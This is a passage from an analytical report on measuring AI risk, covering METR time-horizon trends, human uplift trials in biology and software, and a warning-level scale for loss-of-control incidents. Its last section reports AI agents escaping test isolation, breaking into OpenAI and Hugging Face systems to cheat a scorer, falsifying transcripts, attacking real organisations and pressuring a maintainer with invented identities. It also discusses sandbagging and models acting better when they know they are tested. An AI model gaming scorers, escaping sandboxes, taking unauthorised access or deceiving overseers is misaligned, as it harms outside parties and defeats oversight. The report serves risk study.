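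About 15 percent of METR's task suite is public, and leaving out those tasks lowered Opus 4.6's time horizon by 40 percent, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from five machine-learning research problems. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised those five. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is just very good at this type of problem. That may well be right, but the model's estimated horizon still depends heavily on five of the suite's 228 tasks.

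Automatic scoring makes the measure repeatable but limits it to work that a program can check. A model can sometimes pass by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program, so METR looks for suspicious runs and has several people review them. A harder problem is that a program may accept work that an employer would reject. METR's follow-up research found that agents did substantially worse when people judged the whole result, and Kwa and colleagues had already found that agents did worse on messier tasks.

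METR argues that the growth rate of time horizons generalizes better than their level. Its follow-up work in other fields found similar exponential trends at different absolute lengths, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. At the current rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year, so a field where models manage tasks a hundredth as long as in software would be two years behind, provided its horizon is growing equally fast.

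Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes that proviso. He compares extrapolations of METR's chart with data from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI observed and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about 18 months at the current rate, which is serious but would leave the trend intact. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. If that continues, the trend on test tasks will give the wrong date for real work, however well METR measures the trend. The size of the gap is uncertain, because Naam has only a few months of data and his comparison uses horizons inferred from a different index rather than measured by METR.

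Other recent evidence suggests that real work is harder. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. METR's November update added tasks that require judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing research directions requires judgement too, so these results matter for anyone who uses the time horizon as a warning that AI will automate AI research. The next section covers METR's trial with software developers working on their own projects.

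### Whether every doubling is the same size

The trend is a straight line only on a scale that treats every doubling of human time as an equal step. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) tested whether each doubling adds equal difficulty for AI by estimating the relationship from data on 228 tasks and 26 models. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

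Some of the apparent progress between GPT-4, at about 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at 60 minutes, therefore came from crossing an easy stretch of the scale. This criticism mostly doesn't apply to the recent pace. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 came out nine months apart, and METR measured both on Time Horizon 1.1. The increase from 60 to 320 minutes is 2.4 doublings, or one every 3.7 months. Both horizons are above 30 minutes, so the flat region can't explain that growth, although two models with wide intervals are weak evidence of the pace.

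Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects more broadly that saying AI is accelerating requires a scale on which each unit always represents the same amount of improvement, as degrees Celsius do for temperature, and that no measure of AI capability has one. This is a good reason to distrust claims that general ability is growing exponentially, but it matters less for a warning about a particular event. The choice of scale doesn't affect whether a model can complete month-long software tasks half the time. It does affect the projected date, because a trend that is straight on one scale is curved on another, and extending the straight line gives a different date from extending the curve.

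### How well extrapolation has worked

SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which models fix real problems in open-source software, offers a short-term test of extrapolation. When the AI Futures Project published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, the best score was about 64 percent. The project expected progress to speed up, and its scenario had the score reaching 85 percent by the end of August. According to Aaron Staley, a commenter in tdo's thread, the score in August was 75 percent, a rise of about 11 points instead of the predicted 21.

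Simple extrapolation of the time horizon slightly underestimated progress in 2025. CivAI's *AI models are outperforming expectations* compared that year's models with METR's original 7-month trend and found that o3, Grok 4, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max reached their predicted task lengths one to three months early. More ambitious expectations were less accurate. ryan_greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that large increases in reinforcement learning might bring an eight-hour horizon by August 2025, but GPT-5 reached a little over two hours that month.

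Cotra's experience shows that a single reading can mislead. In January 2026 she forecast a median horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. METR then measured Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, and by early March she thought her forecast was much too conservative. METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to her original median, although it comes from a new set of tasks.

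These are only a few cases from a period of less than two years, but they suggest that extending the trend predicts dates to within a few months for forecasts of a year or less. Nobody has tested longer forecasts, and the 9.5-month projection to month-long tasks is near the limit of what the record supports. Percentage scores are hard to extrapolate well because they can't exceed 100 and tend to rise more slowly as they approach it.

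### What a trend adds to a threshold

A trend can show months in advance that a model will cross a threshold, and how much time is left to respond, whereas the threshold itself gives no signal until it is crossed. Suppose a government wants new rules in place before models can complete month-long tasks, and that testing, reporting and acting take nine months, as in the earlier example of usable lead time. If the time horizon doubles every 7 months, the government can finish that process with about nine months to spare, but if it doubles every 3.6 months, the margin is about two weeks.

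A trend can also reveal acceleration, which a single threshold crossing cannot. The alert buffers in company frameworks depend on a growth rate, and METR's chart is one of the few public sources for it. But acceleration takes time to detect. If the doubling time drops from 7 months to 3.6, the new path pulls ahead of the old one by 0.135 doublings a month. With a single reading that could be wrong by a factor of two, it would take more than seven months to tell the paths apart. Testing several models on the same tasks would reveal the change sooner, because their measurements share many of the same errors.

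METR runs the tests itself, so outsiders get the warning without relying on a developer's own scores. But METR tells readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models, and in May 2026 it had no published horizon for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. The chart also covers public models, so it can lag behind the models companies have in-house.

The trend has no point at which anyone has to act. No particular number of hours marks the start of danger, and each new reading is only somewhat higher than the last, so a company or government can always wait for the next one. The measure also isn't specific to one harm. Longer horizons on software tasks are fairly direct evidence about the automation of AI research and about cyberattacks, but weak evidence about biological weapons, where the obstacles include laboratory work.

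A decision-maker can get around the first problem by attaching a commitment to the projected date. For example, a regulator might agree to begin preparing once the projected date for month-long tasks is less than a year away. It should use the early end of the uncertainty range, because being late is usually worse than being early. If the current 27-hour reading were as uncertain as the one for Opus 4.5, the true horizon could be 2.3 times as long. Month-long tasks would then be about 5 months away instead of 9.5, and a response that takes nine months would finish about four months late.

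## Automated tests compared with trials on people

METR's time horizon and many of the alerts in company safety frameworks come from automated tests, in which a model works alone. But the outcomes of concern often depend on what people can do with a model's help. An uplift trial measures this directly by randomly assigning people to work with or without AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) cautions that the term "uplift" specifies neither a study's design nor the quantity it estimates. To interpret a claim of uplift, readers need to know who took part, what help the comparison group had, and what counted as success.

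Researchers have used both automated tests and trials on people in biology and software development, so the cheaper tests can be checked against the trials in those two fields.

### OpenAI's 2024 study

In January 2024, OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* presented an uplift trial as groundwork for a "tripwire" that would signal the need for caution about biological misuse. The 100 participants were 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 people who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use only the internet and their own knowledge, while the other half also had GPT-4. Everyone completed five written research tasks, and experts graded the answers out of 10 without knowing which participants had used the model.

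GPT-4 raised mean accuracy by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. Neither difference was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons, although it noted that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if that had been the only comparison. The biologists' larger gain is also hard to interpret because they used a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions without refusing, while the students used the ordinary one.

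The study had two kinds of participant and two conditions, which made four groups of only 25 people. With groups that small, a one-sided test at the usual 5 percent level has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations. Accuracy alone involved ten comparisons (five tasks for each kind of participant), and correcting for all ten raises the detectable difference to almost one standard deviation. OpenAI acknowledged that the study could detect only very large effects. The study also tested whether people could find information, not whether they could carry out the work.

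### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more realistic trial, which the non-profit Active Site ran from June to August 2025. Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, whereas earlier laboratory studies had at most about ten participants. It gave 77 of them access to the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. Everyone worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The five tasks used harmless materials but together modelled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence.

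Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the three core tasks, which was the main outcome, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). AI may have helped with growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded with it and 55.3 percent without, a difference just short of statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. The researchers tracked 22 intermediate steps, and the share of people who completed the step was higher with AI for 21 of them, but the steps are not independent evidence because the same people attempted them all. Hong and colleagues later added an analysis that pooled the tasks, and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

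Automated tests from the same period gave a very different impression. OpenAI's o3, one of the models in the trial, had outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on questions about troubleshooting experiments in their own specialities. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that every leading model it tested could beat experts at troubleshooting, the best by almost 90 percent.

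Part of the gap comes from testing on a computer rather than in a lab. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology problems from eight automated tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The AI models were broadly the same as those Active Site used. AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5 percent to over 17 percent. On the virology troubleshooting test, novices scored 5.1 percent without AI and 27.7 percent with it, while experts without AI scored 22.2 percent. The novice scores on the short-answer tests came from only ten people, so the figures are less certain than the large number of questions suggests.

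An odds ratio puts these results on one scale. The odds of success are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing, and the odds ratio is the odds with AI divided by the odds without it. The laboratory figures below are calculated from the trial's counts.

| What novices did | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Solved biology problems on a computer (Zhang and colleagues) | 4.2 | 2.6 to 6.9 |
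| Wrote a feasible laboratory protocol (UK AISI) | 4.7 | 2.8 to 7.9 |
| Grew cells in a laboratory (Hong and colleagues) | 1.8 | 0.9 to 3.5 |
| Completed three core laboratory tasks (Hong and colleagues) | 0.8 | 0.2 to 3.0 |

AI seems to have helped novices much more with written work than with physical work, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, interprets the evidence the same way. But the intervals overlap, so the gap is less certain than the central estimates suggest. UK AISI reports that in its unpublished studies, novices succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with AI, and that heavier users of the model were more likely to succeed. But in the Active Site trial, heavier use did not predict success at growing cells, the only task with enough successes for Hong and colleagues to check.

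Companies have since run their own trials. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon study that asked people with a little scientific training to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Experts then graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. In all four fields, some plans written with AI contained instructions as good as an expert's, but the study confirmed uplift over public sources only in the radiological field. High-quality output therefore does not necessarily mean uplift, since some of what a model supplies is available elsewhere.

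Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small written trial in which novices used either its new model, Beam, or an existing one, Kimi K3. Participants who used Beam scored lower. Reflection states that the difference is not statistically significant, and its laboratory trials are at an early stage.

### How a small trial can miss a real effect

A trial's power, or hit rate, is the probability that it produces a statistically significant result when AI helps by a given amount. Its false-alarm rate is the significance level, usually 5 percent.

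Suppose that 5 percent of novices succeed without AI and 10 percent with it, so that AI doubles the number of people who can do the work. A trial has 75 people in each group. The difference between the two observed success rates has a standard error of

√((0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) / 75) = 0.043

A one-sided test at the 5 percent level needs an observed difference of at least 1.645 standard errors, or about 7 percentage points, to reach significance. The true difference is only 5 points, so the trial would detect a doubling only if chance exaggerated the effect enough, which happens about 32 percent of the time.

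The table repeats the calculation for other success rates. The first row shows what Active Site planned for, and the second shows what biology experts and skilled forecasters predicted when surveyed.

| Success without AI | Success with AI | Power with 75 people per group | People per group for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18.8% | 40.4% | 91% | 53 |
| 12% | 27% | 76% | 84 |
| 5% | 15% | 66% | 109 |
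| 5% | 10% | 32% | 340 |

Active Site planned a sample large enough for the success rates it expected. The work turned out to be much harder, and successes were so rare that the trial lost most of its statistical power. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

Bayes' rule shows how much a negative result from such a trial should change someone's estimate. Suppose someone thinks AI is equally likely to double the success rate or have no effect, and a trial with 32 percent power finds nothing significant. That result would occur 68 percent of the time if AI doubles the success rate and 95 percent of the time if it has no effect, so the probability of a doubling falls only from 50 to 42 percent. With 90 percent power, the same result would reduce it to about 10 percent.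 A finding of "no significant uplift" is therefore weak reassurance unless the report also gives the trial's power.

The 5 percent level may be the wrong choice for a warning. Scientists adopted it to avoid announcing effects that aren't real, but OpenAI pointed out in 2024 that with dangerous capabilities, missing a real effect may be far worse than a false alarm. If the invented trial accepted a 20 percent false-alarm rate, its power would rise from 32 to 63 percent, and a negative result would lower the probability of a doubling to 32 percent instead of 42. One harmless model in five would then set off the warning, which is acceptable only if the response is fairly cheap, such as running a larger trial.

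Active Site's result is weak evidence about how much AI multiplies a novice's chances of success, but fairly strong evidence about how likely novices with AI were to succeed. With 4 successes among 77 people, the 95 percent interval for the success rate with AI runs from about 2 to 13 percent, well below the 27 percent that forecasters had predicted. Most novices with mid-2025 AI could not do this work in eight weeks. METR (2026), whose staff helped to run the trial, reports that this surprise led several people to lower their estimates of the current risk somewhat. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, surveyed the forecasters, who were 30 people with strong forecasting records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists.

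### Developers who were slower with AI

In software, the results of the best-known trial were even further from expectations. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial of 16 developers who had worked for an average of five years on the large open-source projects in the study. Each developer listed real tasks from their projects, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. Across 246 tasks, which took about two hours on average, developers took 19 percent longer when they could use AI, with an interval from 2 to 39 percent.

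The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 percent. Economists had predicted a saving of 39 percent and machine-learning experts 38 percent. AI actually slowed the developers down, so a survey would have got the direction of the effect wrong as well as its size.

The trial produced a significant result with only 16 people because it randomised tasks, not people. Each developer worked both with and without AI, so differences in skill between developers largely cancelled out. Active Site couldn't use this design, because someone who has learned a laboratory technique with AI can't unlearn it. But 16 people are still a small sample of the world's developers, however many tasks they complete.

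The most common model in the trial was probably Claude 3.7 Sonnet or its predecessor. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon of just under an hour suggests that it should save time on a two-hour task. But METR times people who are new to each task, whereas the developers in the trial knew their projects very well and had to meet strict standards for code quality. A model that slowed these developers down could easily still be faster than someone new to the project.

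METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks took the returning developers 18 percent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. Tasks took the new developers 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Both intervals include zero effect. METR considers these estimates unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Between 30 and 50 percent of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one participant finished none of the tasks where AI was not allowed. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also made recruitment harder.

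When developers hold back the tasks where AI helps most, the trial underestimates how much time AI saves. Suppose that all of a developer's tasks take equally long without AI, and that AI saves 10 percent of the time on six tasks out of ten and 50 percent on the other four. If the developer submits only the first six, the trial measures a saving of 10 percent, although the true average is 26 percent. As AI improves, developers will hold back more tasks, so the trial will become less accurate as its result becomes more important. Another problem is that when developers run several AI agents at once, nobody can say how many minutes they spent on each task.

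METR's estimates are best read as a lower limit on how much AI sped up these developers. METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, tasks that the researchers choose, and assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI. Chan and colleagues propose similar comparisons of people and AI inside AI companies.

Surveys are a cheaper substitute for trials. METR (2026) asked people how much AI increased the value of their work. They estimated that AI multiplied it by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected a multiple of 2.5 by March 2027. The first estimate covers the same period as the trial in which developers were slower with AI. The survey had different respondents and asked about value rather than speed, but the gap between belief and measurement in that trial is a good reason to discount the survey's estimates. METR's staff, who knew about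 that gap, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

### Cost and delay

| Study | People | Work | Age of a main model at publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | 100 | Five written tasks, about 3 hours in all | 7 months (GPT-4, June 2023 version) |
| Becker and colleagues, July 2025 | 16 | 246 software tasks of about 2 hours | 5 months (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) |
| Hong and colleagues, February 2026 | 153 | Eight weeks in a laboratory | 9 months (Claude Opus 4) |
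| Zhang and colleagues, February 2026 | 57 | Computer-based problems, up to 13 hours each | 10 months (o3) |

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, and four people worked on it for more than a year. METR's first software trial was much cheaper. At $150 an hour, the pay for 246 two-hour tasks comes to about $74,000, not counting the researchers' time.

Automated tests can be expensive to create. METR estimates that the virology troubleshooting test cost about $0.4 million and that LAB-Bench, a broader set of biology questions, cost $2.9 million, more than the laboratory trial. Reusing a test saves money because running it on another model costs very little. But models now outscore the experts on most such tests within months, and a score above the experts' can no longer rule out danger. This short useful life makes the cost of an automated test closer to that of a trial than it first appears.

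Delay is the more serious disadvantage of trials. Companies typically release a model within days or a few weeks of finishing it, so an eight-week trial can't inform the decision to release. Four new leading models came out while the Active Site trial was running, and by the time its results appeared, Claude Opus 4 was nine months old. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, the best models' horizons grow more than fivefold in nine months. The trial's results are accurate for models that most people had stopped using, but they are little help in judging the models of December 2026.

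### Why automated tests mislead in both directions

Automated biology tests don't measure the manual skill that laboratory work requires. Participants in both Active Site groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment and what healthy cells look like. Over the weeks, participants with AI grew less convinced that it was useful, while those without it grew more convinced that it would have helped them.

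Experts write the test questions, and they know the technical terms and which details matter. A novice has to work out what to ask and judge whether the answer is right. On one molecular biology test in Zhang and colleagues' study, the best model scored 49.2 percent alone, but novices with access to AI scored 25.3 percent. A score that describes the model accurately can therefore overstate what a novice will get from it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that people with some training may gain more than novices because they can ask better questions and check the answers. If so, a trial on novices alone could miss the people AI helps most.

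Contamination, the leaking of test questions into training data, has the same effect. Sarma and colleagues report it for many widely used tests. Suppose a model can solve 60 percent of a set of questions without having seen the answers, but has memorised the answers to a fifth of them. It will score 0.8 × 60 + 20 = 68 percent. Leaked questions can also distort human trials. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants found questions from two of the tests online, which could raise the scores of people without AI and make the uplift look smaller. The researchers stopped collecting data on one of those tests early. Keeping questions private or replacing them every month reduces the problem, but makes the tests cost more to maintain.

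Test scores are too low when testers fail to draw out a model's full ability, a problem called weak elicitation. UK AISI raised a leading model's score on a set of hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points in two weeks by refining its instructions and tools, without changing the model. Weak elicitation affects human trials too. In the Active Site trial, 40 percent of the people with AI never uploaded an image for a model to examine, and everyone in that group had only four hours of training. As people get more practice with AI, an old trial may understate how much even the model it tested can help them.

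METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that AI systems typically know when they are being tested and behave better as a result. Tests of how a model will choose to behave therefore give overly reassuring results. In tests of ability, the danger is that a model deliberately does badly, which is called sandbagging. UK AISI confirmed that models can sandbag subtly when instructed to, but had found no model doing so unprompted in its own tests. Its detection methods became less accurate on a larger model doing more complicated work, partly because an honest mistake on a hard task looks much like a deliberate one.

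Trials may be less exposed to this problem, because months of ordinary requests from novices probably look less like a test than a list of exam questions does. But nobody seems to have checked this, and a model that refuses to help participants or misleads them would lower the measured uplift, just as it would lower a test score.

These errors don't reliably cancel out. Contamination and missing practical skills make a model look more dangerous than it is, while weak elicitation and sandbagging make it look safer. Nobody can tell from the score alone which errors are larger.

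### Calibrating cheap tests with occasional trials

As a compromise, METR proposes continuing to run automated tests on every model and adding thorough trials, perhaps two a year, to check what the test scores mean. Testing several models in one trial makes this more affordable, because most of the cost goes on recruiting people and setting up the laboratory. A company could also share the cost with its competitors or leave the work to a government institute. The Active Site trial was a partial example of this kind of arrangement, since the industry's Frontier Model Forum helped fund it and advised on the design but had no authority over it.

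METR accepts that, under its proposal, a model may be on sale for months before a trial shows that it is dangerous. This is tolerable if the company can still strengthen the safeguards, as it can when it runs the model on its own computers. A company can't recall a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) once it has published them, so METR excludes such releases from its proposal. It also advises companies to build safeguards before any trial shows a need for them, since good filters take months to develop and the warning from a trial already arrives late.

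Calibrating a test requires several models that each have both a test score and a trial result, because a single pair can't show how much real-world success rises with the score. The Active Site trial established that novices can fail in the laboratory even with help from models that outscore virologists on tests, but it can't show what score a model would need for novices to start succeeding. Finding that score requires trials across several generations of models, ideally including some that give clear uplift and some that don't.

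The trials also have to be precise, but the Active Site trial's estimate for its main outcome was not. If researchers repeated the trial with a newer model and the same number of people, and successes were as rare as before, the odds ratio would have to change almost sevenfold between the two trials for the difference to be statistically significant. For growing cells, where about half to two-thirds of people succeed, a change of about 2.5-fold would be enough. Tasks of moderate difficulty and records of how far each person got are therefore much better for calibration, even though completing the whole workflow more closely resembles the danger.

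Testing an old and a new model in the same trial would also help, because chance differences between separate trials would no longer affect the comparison. Reflection did this when it compared Beam with Kimi K3, although with few participants and no laboratory work. The trial would still need a third group without AI, because comparing two models can't show whether both help a great deal.

Results from different trials are comparable only if the participants, the outside help and the scoring are similar. On one long virology task, Zhang and colleagues gave all participants a published paper containing the key method, and the advantage of having AI disappeared. Participants with AI scored 53 percent on average, and those without it scored 58 percent. Gupta and colleagues propose deciding in advance how much training participants may have, which stages of the work count, and how large an effect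 must be to matter. They also separate early signals, which call for a closer look, from confirmed findings. In their own design, some participants wrote a plan without AI and improved it with AI on a second day, but no group had a second day without AI, so part of the improvement may have come from the extra time.

Even a well-measured relationship between scores and uplift will change as people get better at using AI and developers build tools that do more of the work for them. It also stops being useful once models score near the test's maximum. Trials every six months could detect changes in the relationship if each one repeated some tasks from the last. Until several such trials exist, a rising score on a biology test is a good reason to run a trial sooner, but it doesn't reliably show how many more people could do the laboratory work.

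## Warning levels for loss of control and the incidents of 2026

Tests and trials measure what a model can do, or what people can do with its help. Incidents show what models have done to real systems and people, so they are more direct evidence of harm, but they come later. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no consensus on the best warning signs of loss of control and no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. In February 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) proposed a scale of warning levels that might supply such a threshold, and in August it applied the scale to three sets of incidents.

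### The indicators and the levels

The framework, by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, has seven indicators. An indication is documented evidence of one of them, from either a laboratory experiment or a real incident. The indicators came from four closed meetings with AI companies, safety researchers and policy experts, and from interviews and two crisis simulations.

| Indicator | Behaviour to watch for |
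|---|---|
| Scheming | Covertly pursuing unintended goals while appearing to comply |
| Manipulation | Exploiting vulnerable people or weak oversight, including by pressuring operators or coordinating with other AI systems |
| Deception | Systematically creating false beliefs through false statements or omissions |
| Self-preservation | Avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement, or hiding errors |
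| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtaining access, permissions, data or human help beyond what the operator allowed |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursuing a goal that worked in training but causes failure or harm in new situations |
| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually losing safe behaviour over time in use |

Some indicators are much more specific than others. Unauthorised resource acquisition is fairly narrow and leaves traces, such as unexpected network connections, that monitoring software can detect. Goal misgeneralisation is much broader. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count insecure code as an example, citing an analysis that found security flaws in about 12 percent of more than 7,700 AI-generated files. A perfectly controllable model would also write some insecure code, so insecure code as evidence has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

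By February 2026 researchers had also documented each of the seven behaviours in at least one setting, so checking whether each has occurred no longer distinguishes one year from the next. The warning levels add information about where the behaviours occur, how often, and in what combination.

| Level | Criteria |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No indications anywhere, including in research |
| 1, low | Indications only in research or controlled evaluations |
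| 2, medium | Several research findings converging on the same indicator, or isolated production incidents; and/or behaviour that appears in deployment but stays sporadic |
| 3, high | Several production incidents with a consistent pattern across deployments; two or more indicators in the same system or context; and/or sporadic behaviour becoming more frequent, sophisticated or coordinated |
| 4, severe | Widespread production incidents; three or more indicators in a single case; strategic concealment; measurable harm; and/or systems that can operate outside intended limits and actively undermine safety mechanisms |
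| 5, emergency | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective and harm at scale; and/or a system successfully pursuing misaligned goals, with effects cascading through connected systems or critical infrastructure |

IST modelled the scale on others such as the UK's terrorism threat levels. Unlike a tripwire, a level does not commit anyone to a response. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues concede that by Level 4 the systems may already be in use at scale and may act faster than people can respond. Most of the usable lead time therefore has to come from Levels 2 and 3, so the boundary between them is especially important.

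### The incidents of mid-2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. OpenAI intended the models to run in isolation, without internet access. Its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they escaped this isolation and broke into parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An unreleased research model drove most of the activity. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports more than 17,000 recorded events and unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets.

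Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then investigated at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat it. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve honestly.

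OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents, involving six runs and three models, in which Claude gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected to the internet. In the most serious incident, Claude accessed a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In another, malicious software it had published ran on 15 real systems. One model continued its attack after recognising that the target was real, another wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation, and the newest stopped once it recognised that the target was real.

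The third set of incidents came from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), whose *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented identities to put pressure on its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no resulting harm. IST's summary instead gives the totals as 17 actions, 15 of them by Mythos 5.

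These counts mean little without the number of runs and their conditions. AISI found unsanctioned actions in about 8 percent of its runs, while Anthropic found unauthorised access in one run in 23,500, a rate nearly 2,000 times lower. The two organisations counted different things. AISI had also deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, and some of its instructions wrongly implied that the task had no legitimate solution.

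The OpenAI case had earlier warning signs. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents communicating without permission and reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The agents broke into Hugging Face two weeks later. Stopping the evaluation would have taken very little time, so the alert gave enough warning, but the people who saw it did not recognise what it meant.

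### The Level 2 rating

The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), published on 6 August, placed all three sets of incidents at Level 2. It matched the OpenAI case to two indicators, unauthorised resource acquisition and goal misgeneralisation. It matched Anthropic's incidents only to unauthorised resource acquisition, and the worst of AISI's cases to unauthorised resource acquisition, deception and manipulation. It gave this rating because the behaviour had moved from testing into production and because all the cases involved unauthorised resource acquisition.

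Those reasons justify at least Level 2, but they don't rule out a higher level. One criterion for Level 3 is two indicators in the same system or context, and the OpenAI case meets it by IST's own matching. AISI's worst case also meets a criterion for Level 4, which is three indicators in a single case. IST does not explain why it set these criteria aside.

The scale uses "convergence" in two senses, which may be part of the problem. At Level 2, several findings converge on one indicator, while at Level 4, several indicators converge in one case. IST's post begins by citing a convergence of five behaviours, which is the Level 4 sense, but justifies the rating with the Level 2 sense. IST does not match one of the five behaviours, scheming, to any of the cases.

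Level 4 is also hard to apply because its first four conditions are separated by semicolons, which leaves it unclear whether a case must meet all of them or only one. AISI's case qualifies if one is enough, but not if all four are required, because such incidents were not widespread and AISI found no harm.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), an interview with the framework's developers, suggests a simpler test. The step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people could in theory still reverse the situation. None of the incidents reached Level 4 by that test, because AISI ended every run within an hour of the alert, and Hugging Face removed the intruders and rebuilt the affected machines. Reversibility is a sensible criterion, but it can give a different answer from counting indicators, and it doesn't help choose between Levels 2 and 3.

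Analysts could also disagree about what "production" means. The models were under evaluation, but the systems they attacked were in ordinary use.

| How an analyst might read the scale | Resulting level |
|---|---|
| The models were under evaluation, so these were not production incidents | 1 |
| The incidents reached real systems but were isolated | 2 |
| A pattern across organisations, or two indicators in one case, is enough | 3 |
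| Any one condition from the Level 4 list is enough | 4 |

Level 3 seems to fit the written criteria best. Models from two developers behaved similarly in tests run by three organisations, and IST found at least two indicators in two of the three sets of incidents. Later evidence strengthens the case. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) mentions many more instances involving OpenAI's agents that came to light by mid-September, which makes it harder to call the incidents isolated. Wijk and colleagues, whose report came out 20 days after the rating, examined transcripts and found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7 percent of them. The falsifications were small, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer, not people. Whether that counts as "strategic concealment", another of the Level 4 conditions,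 again depends on the wording.

The best argument for a lower rating is that the tests themselves made the behaviour more likely. AISI cautions that it saw a small number of events under very specific conditions and can't say how likely they are elsewhere. But the scale has no rule for discounting an incident on those grounds.

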